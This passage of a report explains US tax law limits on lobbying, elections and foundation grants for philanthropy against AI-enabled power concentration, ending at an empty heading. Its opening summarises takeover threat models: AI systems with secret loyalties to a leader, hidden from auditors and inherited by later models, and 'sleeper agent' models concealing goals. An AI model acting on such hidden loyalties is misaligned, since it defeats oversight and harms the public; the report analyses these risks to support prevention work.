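# Legal and reputational limits on philanthropic funding of work against AI-enabled power concentration

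## The work, its funders and the kinds of organisation that receive the money

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of AI by a small group to gain power that courts, voters, rivals and staff can no longer check. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, a head of government with a few officials, or a ruling party. Some philanthropists pay for work to prevent it, but factors other than their judgement of a project's merit also affect which work gets funded. Charity law restricts what tax-exempt organisations may do about legislation and elections. Donors and grantees also worry about political exposure, the risk that a grant brings hostile publicity, an investigation or official retaliation. Many of the largest donors also have ties to AI companies or governments, whose power the work would limit.

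Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can leak or resign, and workers can strike, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperating. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems better than top human experts could remove this need. The report, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three risk factors.

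One risk factor is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. This could arise without a plot. In the paper's military example, officials hurrying to match a rival country buy robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to follow the law while covertly advancing one person's interests. A chief executive whose company already uses AI systems as its researchers could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on, until a model with the hidden loyalty ran military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people could keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and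 hacking for themselves, perhaps on grounds of security, and could use them to hide a secret loyalty from less well-equipped auditors. All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the paper was published in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once governments and armies use the systems.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a charity that gives career advice, describes two routes besides a coup. Economic forces could make a few people rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and most people could lose their ability to understand events and coordinate. The experts its staff consulted disagreed about which route matters most. Power might also stay dispersed without any intervention, for instance if competition keeps strong models widely available, and clumsy attempts to help could backfire. The disagreement about routes matters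 to a funder because work against a takeover by a company's chief executive is likely to annoy AI companies, while work against a takeover by a head of state is likely to annoy a government.

### What the money could pay for

Technical research is the least political option. It includes methods for detecting secret loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code behind it, and computer security that holds even against a company's senior executives. Company governance covers the rules those executives work under, such as a published specification that forbids models to assist a coup, disclosure of how the company uses its computing power, and access to the strongest models for several independent parties. Only the companies can adopt such rules voluntarily, but donors can pay outsiders to draft them and monitor compliance. Policy research develops similar rules for governments.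 Davidson and two co-authors propose that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Policy researchers are needed to turn proposals like these into contract terms and draft statutes.

Getting a statute passed takes lobbying, which US charity tax law defines as trying to influence specific legislation, either by contacting legislators (direct lobbying) or by urging the public to contact them (grassroots lobbying). Litigation can enforce existing duties, such as a company's commitments to its charitable parent or the legal limits on a government agency. Journalism and whistleblower support are particularly important here because only insiders would see the early signs of a secret loyalty. Donors could also fund election work, from nonpartisan voter registration to advertisements for a candidate, and help activists abroad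 who face governments that use AI for surveillance and censorship.

Organisations already exist to do much of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies; $150,000 for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism; and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. These sums are general support for groups with wider aims, so they do not measure spending on power concentration. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working specifically on that problem, at a handful of organisations.

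### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work, the wider effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It is a grantmaking adviser that also covers global health, farm animals and other causes. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which remains its main source of money. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the organisation was on track to give $2 billion that year.

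The Survival and Flourishing Fund is far smaller but has a budget for work closely related to this subject. It organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. It has set aside $2 million to $4 million of this for a "Freedom Track", whose applicants are asked how to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, corporations or elsewhere.

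The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. Much of its money comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave in 2021, worth about $665 million when it arrived. Longview Philanthropy, in London, advises wealthy donors on AI and other global risks, so the amount it directs each year depends mostly on what its clients decide to give. The established democracy foundations have much more money, including the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations, which each hold more than $10 billion. They also have long experience with courts, elections, the press and activists under hostile governments.

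Two newer sources of money come from the AI companies themselves. One is the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI and can appoint its board. The stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation awarded only about $41 million in grants that year. Its pace has since increased, with $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months, according to a Chinese technology outlet's account of the same filing, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Its programme closest to this subject is AI resilience, which starts with engineered pandemics, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, according to the foundation's *Resilience in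 the age of AI*.

The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the pledge at $112 billion at the company's November 2026 stock-market listing price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that roughly half the staff take part in a donation-matching scheme.

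### The legal forms

US law distinguishes these bodies, and the groups they fund, by what they may do with money and what tax relief their donors receive. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities in the ordinary sense. Donors can deduct gifts to them, and they may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(3) organisation with many donors, or with support from the public, is a public charity and may lobby within limits. Most research groups and think tanks in the field are public charities. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) body that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It faces stricter rules, including penalty taxes on most lobbying spending. Good Ventures and Ford are private foundations. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, although it depends on one company's shares.

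A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, which the sponsor may refuse. These accounts suit people who have suddenly come into money and have not yet decided where to give it. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy to offer them to its staff.

Donations to other kinds of organisation are not tax-deductible, but these organisations have more political freedom. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some election work. Charities often set up an affiliated 501(c)(4). For example, the Center for AI Safety is a public charity and its Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). Tallinn's 2025 round included money for both. A PAC, or political action committee, spends on elections and reports its donors. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums but may not give to candidates.

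A donor can also use a company of their own, usually a limited liability company (LLC). Moving money into it earns no charitable deduction, but the owner can then use the same company to give to charities, invest, lobby and pay for politics. Anthropic chose an LLC for the Public Benefit Fund, to which it plans to commit 5% of its shares, and explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it wanted room to move between forms of giving. In the same announcement it ruled out using any of that equity for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad, a restriction that the legal form did not require.

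### One grant, from idea to payment

Suppose a former government lawyer wants to persuade a US state to require audits of AI models for secret loyalties, and to defend company employees who report them. The lawyer may never apply for funding. They may mistakenly believe that charities cannot work on legislation at all, or hear from colleagues that a certain funder avoids anything that looks partisan. They may also worry that applying would hurt their chances of advising AI companies later.

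Funders' staff can stop the project just as early, because much of what they pay for begins with them. Berger wrote that many of Coefficient's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or in effect built the organisation. If a programme officer sees the same gap as the lawyer but expects trouble from filling it, nobody applies and there is no record of a rejection. This stage is therefore very hard to study, and it is easy to blame a constraint for a grant that a funder passed over on the merits. When Smith suggested to Berger that donors like Coefficient were not investing in American democracy, Berger replied that they did spend on it, and did not spend more partly because it was less neglected than other subjects.

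The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried two remedies for missing proposals. In 2024 it created a committee that makes grants on its own initiative, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It also split off the Freedom Track and a parallel Fairness Track. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* argues that some values come to look left-wing or right-wing, and that a process dependent on bipartisan consensus then under-represents them even when everyone would benefit. Separate evaluators who hold the value may encourage applications from people who would otherwise not apply.

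If the lawyer does apply, Tallinn's fund accepts a nonprofit project only if it has charity status or a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money for the project and is legally responsible for how the project spends it. A sponsor can turn the lawyer away to stay within its own lobbying limit or to protect its reputation. The fund does not accept nonprofits in countries considered adversarial to the US.

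People chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers then screen the applications and decide whether to award an advance, which also guarantees a place in the main round. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds received an advance. The main round takes six to eight months. Each evaluator estimates how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn specifies how much weight to give each evaluator. Software combines the estimates and weights into recommended sums, which Tallinn can adjust.

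Reputational screening means rejecting a grant because of how it would reflect on the donor. It can enter a funding decision as a low score from an evaluator or as a final adjustment. A financial tie can enter the same way, for example if the donor owns shares in a company that the lawyer might sue. Nobody has to write either reason down. Berger expects Coefficient to become more cautious as it works with more donors, and called the temptation "natural and somewhat appropriate", but argued that the organisation must keep making bets that seem weird.

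After a favourable evaluation, the funder's lawyers have to ask whether the purpose is charitable, how much of the work is lobbying, and whether the work can legally be funded from the intended source. They can often solve a problem by splitting the project. For example, a charity can defend employees while a 501(c)(4) campaigns for a bill, using money for which the donor gets no deduction. However, a second organisation needs its own board and accounts, so a small project may decide to drop the campaign.

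After an adviser approves a grant, the donor or the board of the donor's foundation still has to agree, and the sponsor of a donor-advised fund can decline. Tallinn's fund warns that some of its published recommendations may never become grants because they prove too difficult or slow to complete. Sometimes the money is not available yet. For example, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

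The fund publishes the name of each organisation, the amount granted and the charity that receives the money. It does not always name the people who chose the grants. Three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 stayed anonymous, possibly from fear of attention or just to avoid pressure from applicants. The lawyer cannot stay anonymous. Any official or company that dislikes the work can now look up who pays for it, and the donor will know that when the grant comes up for renewal.

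## What US law lets a charity do about legislation and elections

A former government lawyer who wants a state to require audits of AI systems for secret loyalties could do most of that work through a public charity. The charity could not support or oppose candidates at all, but it could do a considerable amount of lobbying, and lawsuits and most attempts to influence government agencies would not count towards its lobbying limit.

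In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an organisation's argument that the lobbying limit violated freedom of speech. The court reasoned that Congress had simply chosen not to subsidise lobbying through tax exemption and deductible donations, and had silenced nobody. The court has never ruled on a free-speech challenge to the campaign ban, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement of Prohibition on Political Campaign* (2026). But a federal appeals court relied on *Regan* when it upheld the ban against a church that had bought newspaper advertisements opposing Bill Clinton in 1992.

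### The ban on campaign intervention

Section 501(c)(3) forbids charities to "participate in, or intervene in" a campaign for or against any candidate for public office. The ban is called the Johnson Amendment, after Lyndon Johnson, who added it to the tax code as a senator in 1954. It applies to local, state and federal elections, and covers published statements as well as money. Even a small amount of campaign activity breaks it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can respond by revoking the charity's tax exemption, taxing the money it spent on the activity, or both.

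The law clearly bars a charity from endorsing a candidate or donating to a campaign. In less clear cases, the IRS weighs all the facts and circumstances. Its main guidance is *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007), which considers 21 hypothetical situations. In these examples, a charity may run a neutral voter registration stall, but not a phone bank that asks voters for their views and then reminds only those who agree with one candidate to vote. A charity's chief executive may endorse a candidate as a private citizen, but not in the charity's newsletter or at its official meetings.

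Criticism of officials is harder to judge, and work against power concentration often requires it. Independent Sector's *Issue Advocacy vs Electioneering* (2022), a guide from an association of charities and foundations, lists the factors the IRS considers. They include whether a statement identifies a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's positions, mentions voting, or is made near an election. The IRS also considers whether the issue already divides the candidates and whether the charity has a record of work on it. A link to a non-election event, such as a scheduled vote on a bill, counts in the charity's favour.

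Two of the IRS's situations show how these factors combine. In one, a university buys newspaper advertisements shortly before a primary in which a senator is a candidate. They criticise the senator's past opposition to education funding and ask readers to call the senator about a bill. The IRS finds no violation because the Senate is about to vote on the bill, education has not divided the candidates, and the advertisements do not mention the election. In the other, a charity broadcasts radio advertisements shortly before a governor stands for re-election, giving statistics on underfunded schools and asking listeners to tell the governor what they think. The advertisements never describe the governor's position, but the IRS still finds a violation because the governor's opponent has made school funding a campaign issue, no vote is due in the legislature, and the charity has not been running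 similar advertisements.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a governor running for re-election has bought an AI system that ranks residents for police attention. A charity that has published quarterly reports on the system for two years can probably publish the next one on schedule in October. A second charity that has never worked on policing buys October advertisements urging residents to tell the governor what they think of being ranked. If the governor's opponent is already campaigning against the system and no vote on it is due, the second charity's situation matches the schools case in almost every fact.

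Leaving out the governor's name may not help. The Congressional Research Service's *Political Ads* explains that the IRS can find that a charity has shown a preference even if it never names a candidate. Waiting until after the election would be safer, but too late for voters to act on the information. That is a drawback for work against power concentration, since elections are one of the main checks the work is meant to protect.

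The ban does not stop a charity from criticising people who are not candidates, such as the chief executive of an AI company, an appointed intelligence chief or a president who is not running again. The charity can do this even just before an election, provided the criticism is not a disguised attack on someone who is running. Work on power concentration inside companies is therefore much less likely to break the ban than work on elected leaders.

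Charities rarely lose their exemption for breaking the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's auditors counted 205 charities, out of more than a million, that the IRS investigated for alleged campaign activity from 2010 to 2017. In an earlier letter to political parties, the IRS (2008) said it had examined fewer than half of the allegations it had received since 2004, and had found intervention in over two-thirds of the organisations it examined. It sent a warning in most of these cases and proposed revocation "only in a few egregious cases". A careful charity therefore faces a small risk of losing its exemption, but its lawyers cannot tell it exactly where the boundary is, and the vague rule leaves room for politically motivated enforcement.

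### The churches' case

Two Texas churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS in August 2024, arguing that the ban violated their freedom of speech and religion. The government at first defended the ban, citing *Regan*, but changed its position under the new administration. The *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Judgment* (National Religious Broadcasters and IRS, 2025) asked a federal court to approve a narrower reading. Under this reading, a house of worship does not intervene in a campaign when it speaks to its congregation, in connection with services and through its usual channels, about electoral politics "viewed through the lens of religious faith". The motion compared such speech to a family discussion of candidates.

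The proposed order would have stopped the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches for this kind of speech, but it would not have protected anyone else, including the two religious nonprofits that had sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Religious Broadcasters v. Werfel*, Americans United for Separation of Church and State, an advocacy charity, objected that secular charities would still be unable to endorse candidates through their own channels.

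Judge J. Campbell Barker dismissed the case on 31 March 2026 without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. Two federal statutes prevent courts from blocking taxes in advance, and Barker held that the parties could not avoid them by agreeing with each other. A charity that wants to challenge the ban may therefore have to lose its exemption first and then contest the loss in court, a risk few funders would want a grantee to take.

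Three days after the dismissal, the Treasury announced that it would issue guidance for houses of worship and would set a release date later in the year. The announcement, *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026), repeated the narrower reading from the joint motion and distinguished sermons from "broader political activity". The plaintiffs appealed, and in September the Justice Department filed a brief on their side, arguing that enforcement against such speech would interfere in the internal affairs of churches. According to the lead plaintiff's account, *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), the appeal concerns only whether Barker was right to dismiss the case. The appeals court had not ruled by 1 October, when *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court* (Brumley, 2026) reported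 on the brief.

Some pastors already endorse candidates openly. Christianity Daily's *Megachurch Pastor's Political Endorsements Renew Debate Over Johnson Amendment* (2026) describes one in New Mexico who backed two Republicans before the November 2026 elections. But the law firm Holtzman Vogel warned in *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026) that the existing rules apply in full until new guidance arrives. A secular charity that works on AI would not benefit directly even if the churches won everything they asked for.

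### Two ways to measure lobbying

Charities have more freedom with legislation than with elections. Unless a charity chooses a different test, the tax code requires only that lobbying be "no substantial part" of its activities. The IRS has never put a number on "substantial". It considers all the relevant facts, including the time and money a charity devotes to lobbying, according to a memo from the Children's Hospital Association (2018). Unpaid work also counts, such as volunteers' calls to legislators and social media posts. Most tax practitioners advise that it is safe for lobbying to make up 3–5% of a charity's overall activities, according to *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), a guide from Alliance for Justice, which trains charities in advocacy.

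A charity that exceeds this unstated limit can lose its exemption. It then owes a tax of 5% of its lobbying spending for that year, and the IRS can impose another 5% on managers who approved the spending knowing that it would probably lead the charity to lose its exemption. These penalties give a cautious board reason to stay well below any figure its lawyers suggest.

Congress created an alternative in 1976 because of concerns about this test. Under section 501(h), a public charity can elect to have the IRS measure its lobbying by expenditure alone. The charity files a one-page form, and the election applies to that whole tax year. Churches and private foundations cannot make this election. The limit depends on the charity's exempt purpose expenditures, which are roughly its whole budget apart from some fundraising and investment costs. The scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*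 allows 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. At most a quarter of the charity's limit may go to grassroots lobbying.

For a charity that spends $3 million a year, the calculation is:

- 20% of the first $500,000 = $100,000
- 15% of the next $500,000 = $75,000
- 10% of the next $500,000 = $50,000
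- 5% of the remaining $1.5 million = $75,000

The charity may therefore spend up to $300,000 on lobbying, including up to $75,000 on grassroots lobbying. If it does no grassroots lobbying, it can spend the whole $300,000 on direct lobbying. Under the default test, practitioners' rule of thumb would have put the limit at $90,000 to $150,000, and volunteers' time would also have counted as lobbying.

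A charity's lobbying allowance is $225,000 on its first $1.5 million of spending, plus 5% of any spending above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity reaches the maximum at $17 million of spending, and growing further doesn't raise its allowance.

| Annual spending | Total lobbying limit | Grassroots limit | Total limit as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
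| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 | 15% |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $75,000 | 10% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2% |

Congress has never raised the cap for inflation. A million dollars in 1976 would be worth more than $5 million today. A very large charity might therefore prefer the default test, despite its uncertainty. For a charity with a $50 million budget, 3–5% would be $1.5 million to $2.5 million. Most groups that work on AI and power are far smaller, so the election is usually better for them.

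The penalties are also milder for a charity that has made the election. The legal article *Lobbying Activities of Tax-exempt Nonprofit Organizations* explains that such a charity pays a 25% tax on its excess lobbying. If the $3 million charity spent $360,000 on direct lobbying in a year, it would exceed its limit by $60,000 and owe $15,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying normally exceeded 150% of the limit, which the regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, generally tests over four years. With a constant budget, the charity would have to spend more than $1.8 million on all lobbying over that period, or more than $450,000 on grassroots lobbying, so one expensive campaign is unlikely to end its exemption.

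### What does not count as lobbying

Part 56 of the Treasury's section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines lobbying quite narrowly for charities that make the election. A message counts only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Direct lobbying includes such messages to legislators' staff and to other officials involved in making the law. A message to the public must also encourage people to act, for example by telling them to contact their senator or by giving them a petition to sign. An article that only praises a bill is usually not lobbying. Paid mass-media advertising in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill is an exception, and can count even if it doesn't ask people to contact anyone.

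Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet. If the former government lawyer drafts a model statute on AI audits and asks a legislator to sponsor it, that is lobbying, but publishing research on why audits are necessary generally isn't lobbying.

Nonpartisan analysis may reach a conclusion for or against a bill, but it must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. It cannot directly urge readers to contact legislators, and the charity cannot distribute it only to people on one side. Calling a campaign document "research" does not exempt it. If a charity later adds an appeal to contact legislators, the research costs from the previous six months may count as grassroots lobbying, unless the charity had first distributed the research widely for other purposes.

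Technical advice is exempt if a legislative committee or another government body asks for it in writing. An invitation from a single legislator is not enough, and the charity must make its answer available to every member of the body that asked. A charity may also lobby in self-defence, by telling legislators its view of a bill that would affect its own existence, powers, tax exemption or ability to receive deductible gifts. For example, a charity that criticises government AI could oppose a bill to remove the tax exemption of such groups, and this would not count against its lobbying allowance. The exception does not cover a bill that threatens only the people the charity serves.

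Under the lobbying tests, legislation means action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or voters in a ballot measure. It does not include action by courts or most agencies. A charity may therefore file lawsuits, comment on a proposed regulation, ask a president for an executive order or urge a defence ministry to buy AI from several suppliers, and none of this counts towards its lobbying limit. This is especially useful for work on AI-enabled power concentration, because executive officials make many of the important decisions about military and police AI through procurement and internal rules.

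Asking a governor to sign or veto a bill is lobbying, because the governor is then taking part in legislation. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out that some contact with executive officials can also require registration and quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a separate law that applies to charities. Registration makes the activity public but does not reduce what a charity may do.

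### A bill, a lawsuit and a ballot measure

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill to stop any single official from controlling a police AI system alone. A charity with a $3 million budget has made the 501(h) election. It spends $120,000 on a balanced study of how police forces use AI and $20,000 on testimony that a committee requested in writing. Neither counts toward its lobbying limits. It then spends $90,000 on meetings where its staff ask legislators to support the bill, and $60,000 on emails asking the public to call them. The charity has now used $150,000 of its $300,000 total lobbying limit, but it has only $15,000 left under its $75,000 limit for grassroots lobbying.

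If the charity had spent $200,000 on the public appeal, its total of $290,000 would still have been legal, but it would have exceeded the grassroots limit by $125,000 and owed $31,250 in tax. It would have had more room if it had written to its own members, because asking members to contact legislators themselves counts as direct lobbying. Members can include people who have given more than a token amount of money or time, so a charity with many small donors can mobilise far more people than the grassroots limit alone would allow.

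Lawsuits don't count towards the lobbying allowance, so the same charity could spend its whole $3 million on a case against a police force's AI surveillance programme, if litigation served its charitable purpose, and still have its full $300,000 for lobbying. The lobbying tests would matter again if the charity won and the legislature then considered a bill to authorise the programme. The campaign ban applies throughout, so advertisements about the case that attacked a governor shortly before an election could still be illegal.

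Campaigning for a ballot measure to ban the programme would also be lobbying. Voters act as the legislators, so advertisements asking them to vote yes are direct lobbying, and the charity can spend its full $300,000 allowance on them instead of being held to the $75,000 grassroots limit. It may say "vote yes" because the ban on campaigning covers only candidates, but it cannot tell voters to support the measure and reject the governor who opposes it. State campaign-finance law may also require it to report its spending and some of its donors. The allowance would fund a substantial effort in a city, but statewide campaigns in places like California can cost tens of millions of dollars, and even the $1 million maximum would be a small contribution.

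### Why charities lobby less than they may

The best-known evidence on how much charities lobby comes from *A Voice for Nonprofits* (2003), by the political scientist Jeffrey Berry with David Arons. It draws on a national survey from 2000, which 1,738 charities answered (a 64% response rate). The researchers asked charities how often they contacted policymakers and tested their knowledge of the law. Only 72% knew that a charity may support or oppose federal legislation, and only about half knew that a charity with federal grants may still lobby with its other money.

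Berry and Arons also surveyed charities that had made the 501(h) election, which only a few per cent of all charities had done at the time. These charities contacted legislators more often and knew the rules better than those that had not made the election. Berry and Arons attributed much of the difference to the vague default test. Their comparison supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because charities that already plan to lobby have the strongest reason to learn the rules and file the form.

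*The Retreat of Influence* (2023), a study by Lewis Faulk, Mirae Kim and Heather MacIndoe for Independent Sector, found much less lobbying. In its nationally representative survey of public charities, only 25% said they had ever lobbied, compared with 74% in the 2000 survey, and 31% had done any advocacy or lobbying in the previous five years. Charities' knowledge of the rules had also declined. A fall of 49 percentage points in two decades is very large, so some of it may come from differences in the samples and the wording of the questions.

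Misunderstanding of the law fits the evidence on this decline better than the limits themselves do. The 501(h) scale was the same in both years, and the default test had not become stricter. If the limits were holding charities back, many would lobby up to their allowance, but most reported no lobbying at all. Someone who believes that charities cannot lobby will not use the allowance or look for the form that makes it clearer.

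But not lobbying can also cause ignorance of the rules, since an organisation with no interest in legislation has little reason to study them. Many charities want nothing from a legislature. Others lack money and skilled staff, fear offending a government that funds them, or wrongly assume that foundation grants can never go to a charity that lobbies. The surveys cannot separate these causes, because they measured charities' knowledge and behaviour at the same time. A stronger test would be to train a random selection of charities in the rules and see whether they lobbied more than the others.

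Neither survey separates out groups that work on AI. Policy organisations with their own lawyers probably understand the rules much better than the average charity, and some already have an affiliated 501(c)(4) for work that would exceed the limits. Misunderstanding is more likely in a small technical group whose researchers have never dealt with a legislature. If such a group refuses to send a committee its findings on secret loyalties for fear of losing its tax exemption, a few hours of legal advice would probably change its mind.

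## The extra rules for private foundations and donor-advised funds

Private foundations have no lobbying allowance. Under section 4945 of the tax code, a foundation owes an excise tax on money that it spends on lobbying or electioneering, or that it earmarks for someone else to spend that way. As a result, a public charity with many foundations among its largest donors may have a lobbying allowance of several hundred thousand dollars but lack money to spend on lobbying. Donor-advised funds face looser rules on lobbying, but the sponsoring charity owns the money in each account and can refuse to send it where the donor asks.

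### The tax on lobbying and elections

The tax code calls these payments "taxable expenditures". The law firm Hurwit & Associates' guide, *Taxable Expenditures (IRC Section 4945)*, lists voter registration drives and attempts to influence legislation or a public election, with exceptions. A fellowship for travel or study also counts unless the IRS has approved the foundation's selection procedure in advance.

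The foundation owes 20% of the amount, according to the statute in Counsel Stack's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*. A manager who agreed to the payment knowing that it was taxable owes 5%, up to $10,000 for any one expenditure, according to the IRS. Managers include directors, trustees and senior staff. The foundation must then correct the payment, which mainly means recovering as much of the money as it can. If it doesn't do so in time, it owes another 100%, according to PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*. A manager who refuses to agree to the correction can owe another 50%, up to $20,000. Some reference copies of the rules are out of date. MSSU's *Reg. 53.4945-1 Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, on a university website, still lists the foundation's rate as 10%, but Congress doubled most of these initial taxes in 2006.

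If a foundation gives a charity $200,000 to pay for meetings where the charity's staff ask state legislators to pass an AI audit bill, the foundation owes $40,000 in tax, and the managers who knowingly approved the grant owe $10,000 between them. If the foundation doesn't correct the payment, it owes another $200,000, which brings its total tax to $240,000, more than the grant. The charity owes nothing if it stayed within its own lobbying limit.

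Foundations can still pay directly for a lot of policy work. The exceptions for nonpartisan analysis, technical advice and self-defence apply to them much as they do to public charities, and for both, lawsuits and comments on agency rules do not count as lobbying. A foundation could fund all of a balanced study of police AI, or a lawsuit against a police force that misuses it.

Election work is harder to fund. A foundation may earmark money for voter registration only if the grantee is a nonpartisan charity that works in at least five states, operates in more than one election period, and draws its support from a range of donors. A registration drive held only in a state whose governor has bought a system for ranking residents would fail this test, even if it registered everyone who asked.

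### Two ways to fund a charity that lobbies

Treasury regulations give foundations two ways to fund a public charity that lobbies without owing tax on the grant. The simpler is a general support grant, which the charity can use for any of its work. The foundation must not earmark the grant for lobbying, but it may know that the charity lobbies, and the charity may spend the money on lobbying within its own legal limits. If a foundation gives $500,000 in general support and the charity later decides to spend $100,000 of it lobbying for an audit law, neither owes tax.

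A grant is earmarked if there is an agreement, written or oral, to use the money for lobbying. If a programme officer tells the charity by phone that the grant is for the audit bill, and the charity accepts on those terms, the grant is earmarked even if the grant letter describes it as general support.

General support gives the foundation little control, however, and a donor who cares about secret loyalties may not want to support everything else a think tank does. The other option is a grant for a specific project. The foundation still must not earmark the money for lobbying, and the grant must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget.

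Suppose the former government lawyer's project has a budget of $1 million for the year, which a public charity has agreed to host:

- $500,000 for research on how auditors could detect secret loyalties
- $300,000 for the legal defence of employees who report them
- $200,000 for persuading legislators to require audits

The steps are:

1. The charity gives the foundation a budget that separates lobbying from everything else.
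2. The foundation subtracts the lobbying from the total: $1 million − $200,000 = $800,000.
3. It gives up to $800,000 for the project, under an agreement that does not earmark any of the grant for lobbying.
4. The charity raises the remaining $200,000 elsewhere, for example from individuals.

If the foundation gave $900,000, the $100,000 above the limit would lose its protection, and the foundation could owe $20,000 in tax. The limit applies to each foundation's grants to the project separately, so a second foundation could give the missing $200,000 if it didn't earmark the money for lobbying either. A cautious charity may still prefer to raise that part from individuals because its accounts would be easier to defend.

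The foundation can rely on the charity's budget, or on a statement signed by one of the charity's officers, unless it has reason to doubt the figures. It does not have to trace each dollar afterwards. If legislators take up the audit bill sooner than expected and the charity spends $300,000 on lobbying, the original grant remains safe. But the foundation now knows the budget was wrong and should take that into account before making another payment.

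The limit applies separately to each year of a longer grant. If the charity budgets $1 million a year, with $200,000 for lobbying in the first year and $400,000 in the second, the foundation's maximum falls from $800,000 to $600,000. This can be awkward for work on legislation, since a charity often doesn't know which year a bill will come to a vote.

### Grants to 501(c)(4)s and foreign groups

Both routes are for grants to public charities. A foundation can also pay a 501(c)(4), a foreign group or a business to do charitable work, but it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", a set of duties to ensure the recipient spends the money as agreed.

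Before making the grant, the foundation looks into the recipient's management, history and reliability. The recipient then signs an agreement to spend the money only on the stated charitable purpose, to keep records, to report at least once a year and to repay anything it misspends. It must also promise not to use the money for lobbying or elections. A recipient that isn't a charity has to keep the grant in a separate fund. The foundation describes the grant in its own annual tax return, which the public can read. If the foundation learns that the recipient has diverted money, it must try to recover the money and withhold further payments in the meantime.

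A foundation could therefore pay a 501(c)(4) to study how armies buy AI and to publish the results, but not to campaign for a bill based on the study. A foundation's general support to a public charity can end up paying for some lobbying, but its grant to a 501(c)(4) cannot pay for any, even though 501(c)(4)s exist partly to lobby. The grant may still help the campaign indirectly by freeing money the 501(c)(4) would otherwise have spent on research.

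For a foreign group, the foundation can instead get written advice from a qualified tax lawyer or accountant that the group is equivalent to a US public charity, and then treat it as one. The adviser needs documents about the group's constitution and finances, which a small group of activists under a hostile government may be unable or afraid to provide.

Section 4966 of the tax code has similar rules for donor-advised funds. A sponsor may pay a US public charity without special supervision. It can also pay a 501(c)(4) or a foreign group for charitable work, but it must exercise expenditure responsibility or owe a tax of 20% of the grant. Many sponsors refuse to make these grants because they don't want the paperwork. A sponsor cannot pay an individual from a donor-advised fund. If a donor wants to use a fund to help an engineer who resigned from an AI company to report a secret loyalty,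 the donor has to give to a charity that supports whistleblowers and let it decide whom to help.

The sponsor has more freedom to fund lobbying than a foundation does, because it is a public charity. It can make general support grants to charities that lobby. It could also earmark a grant for lobbying, but the grant would count towards the sponsor's own lobbying limit. All its donors share that limit, and few sponsors are likely to want to ration it among them.

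### Why foundations are often stricter than the law

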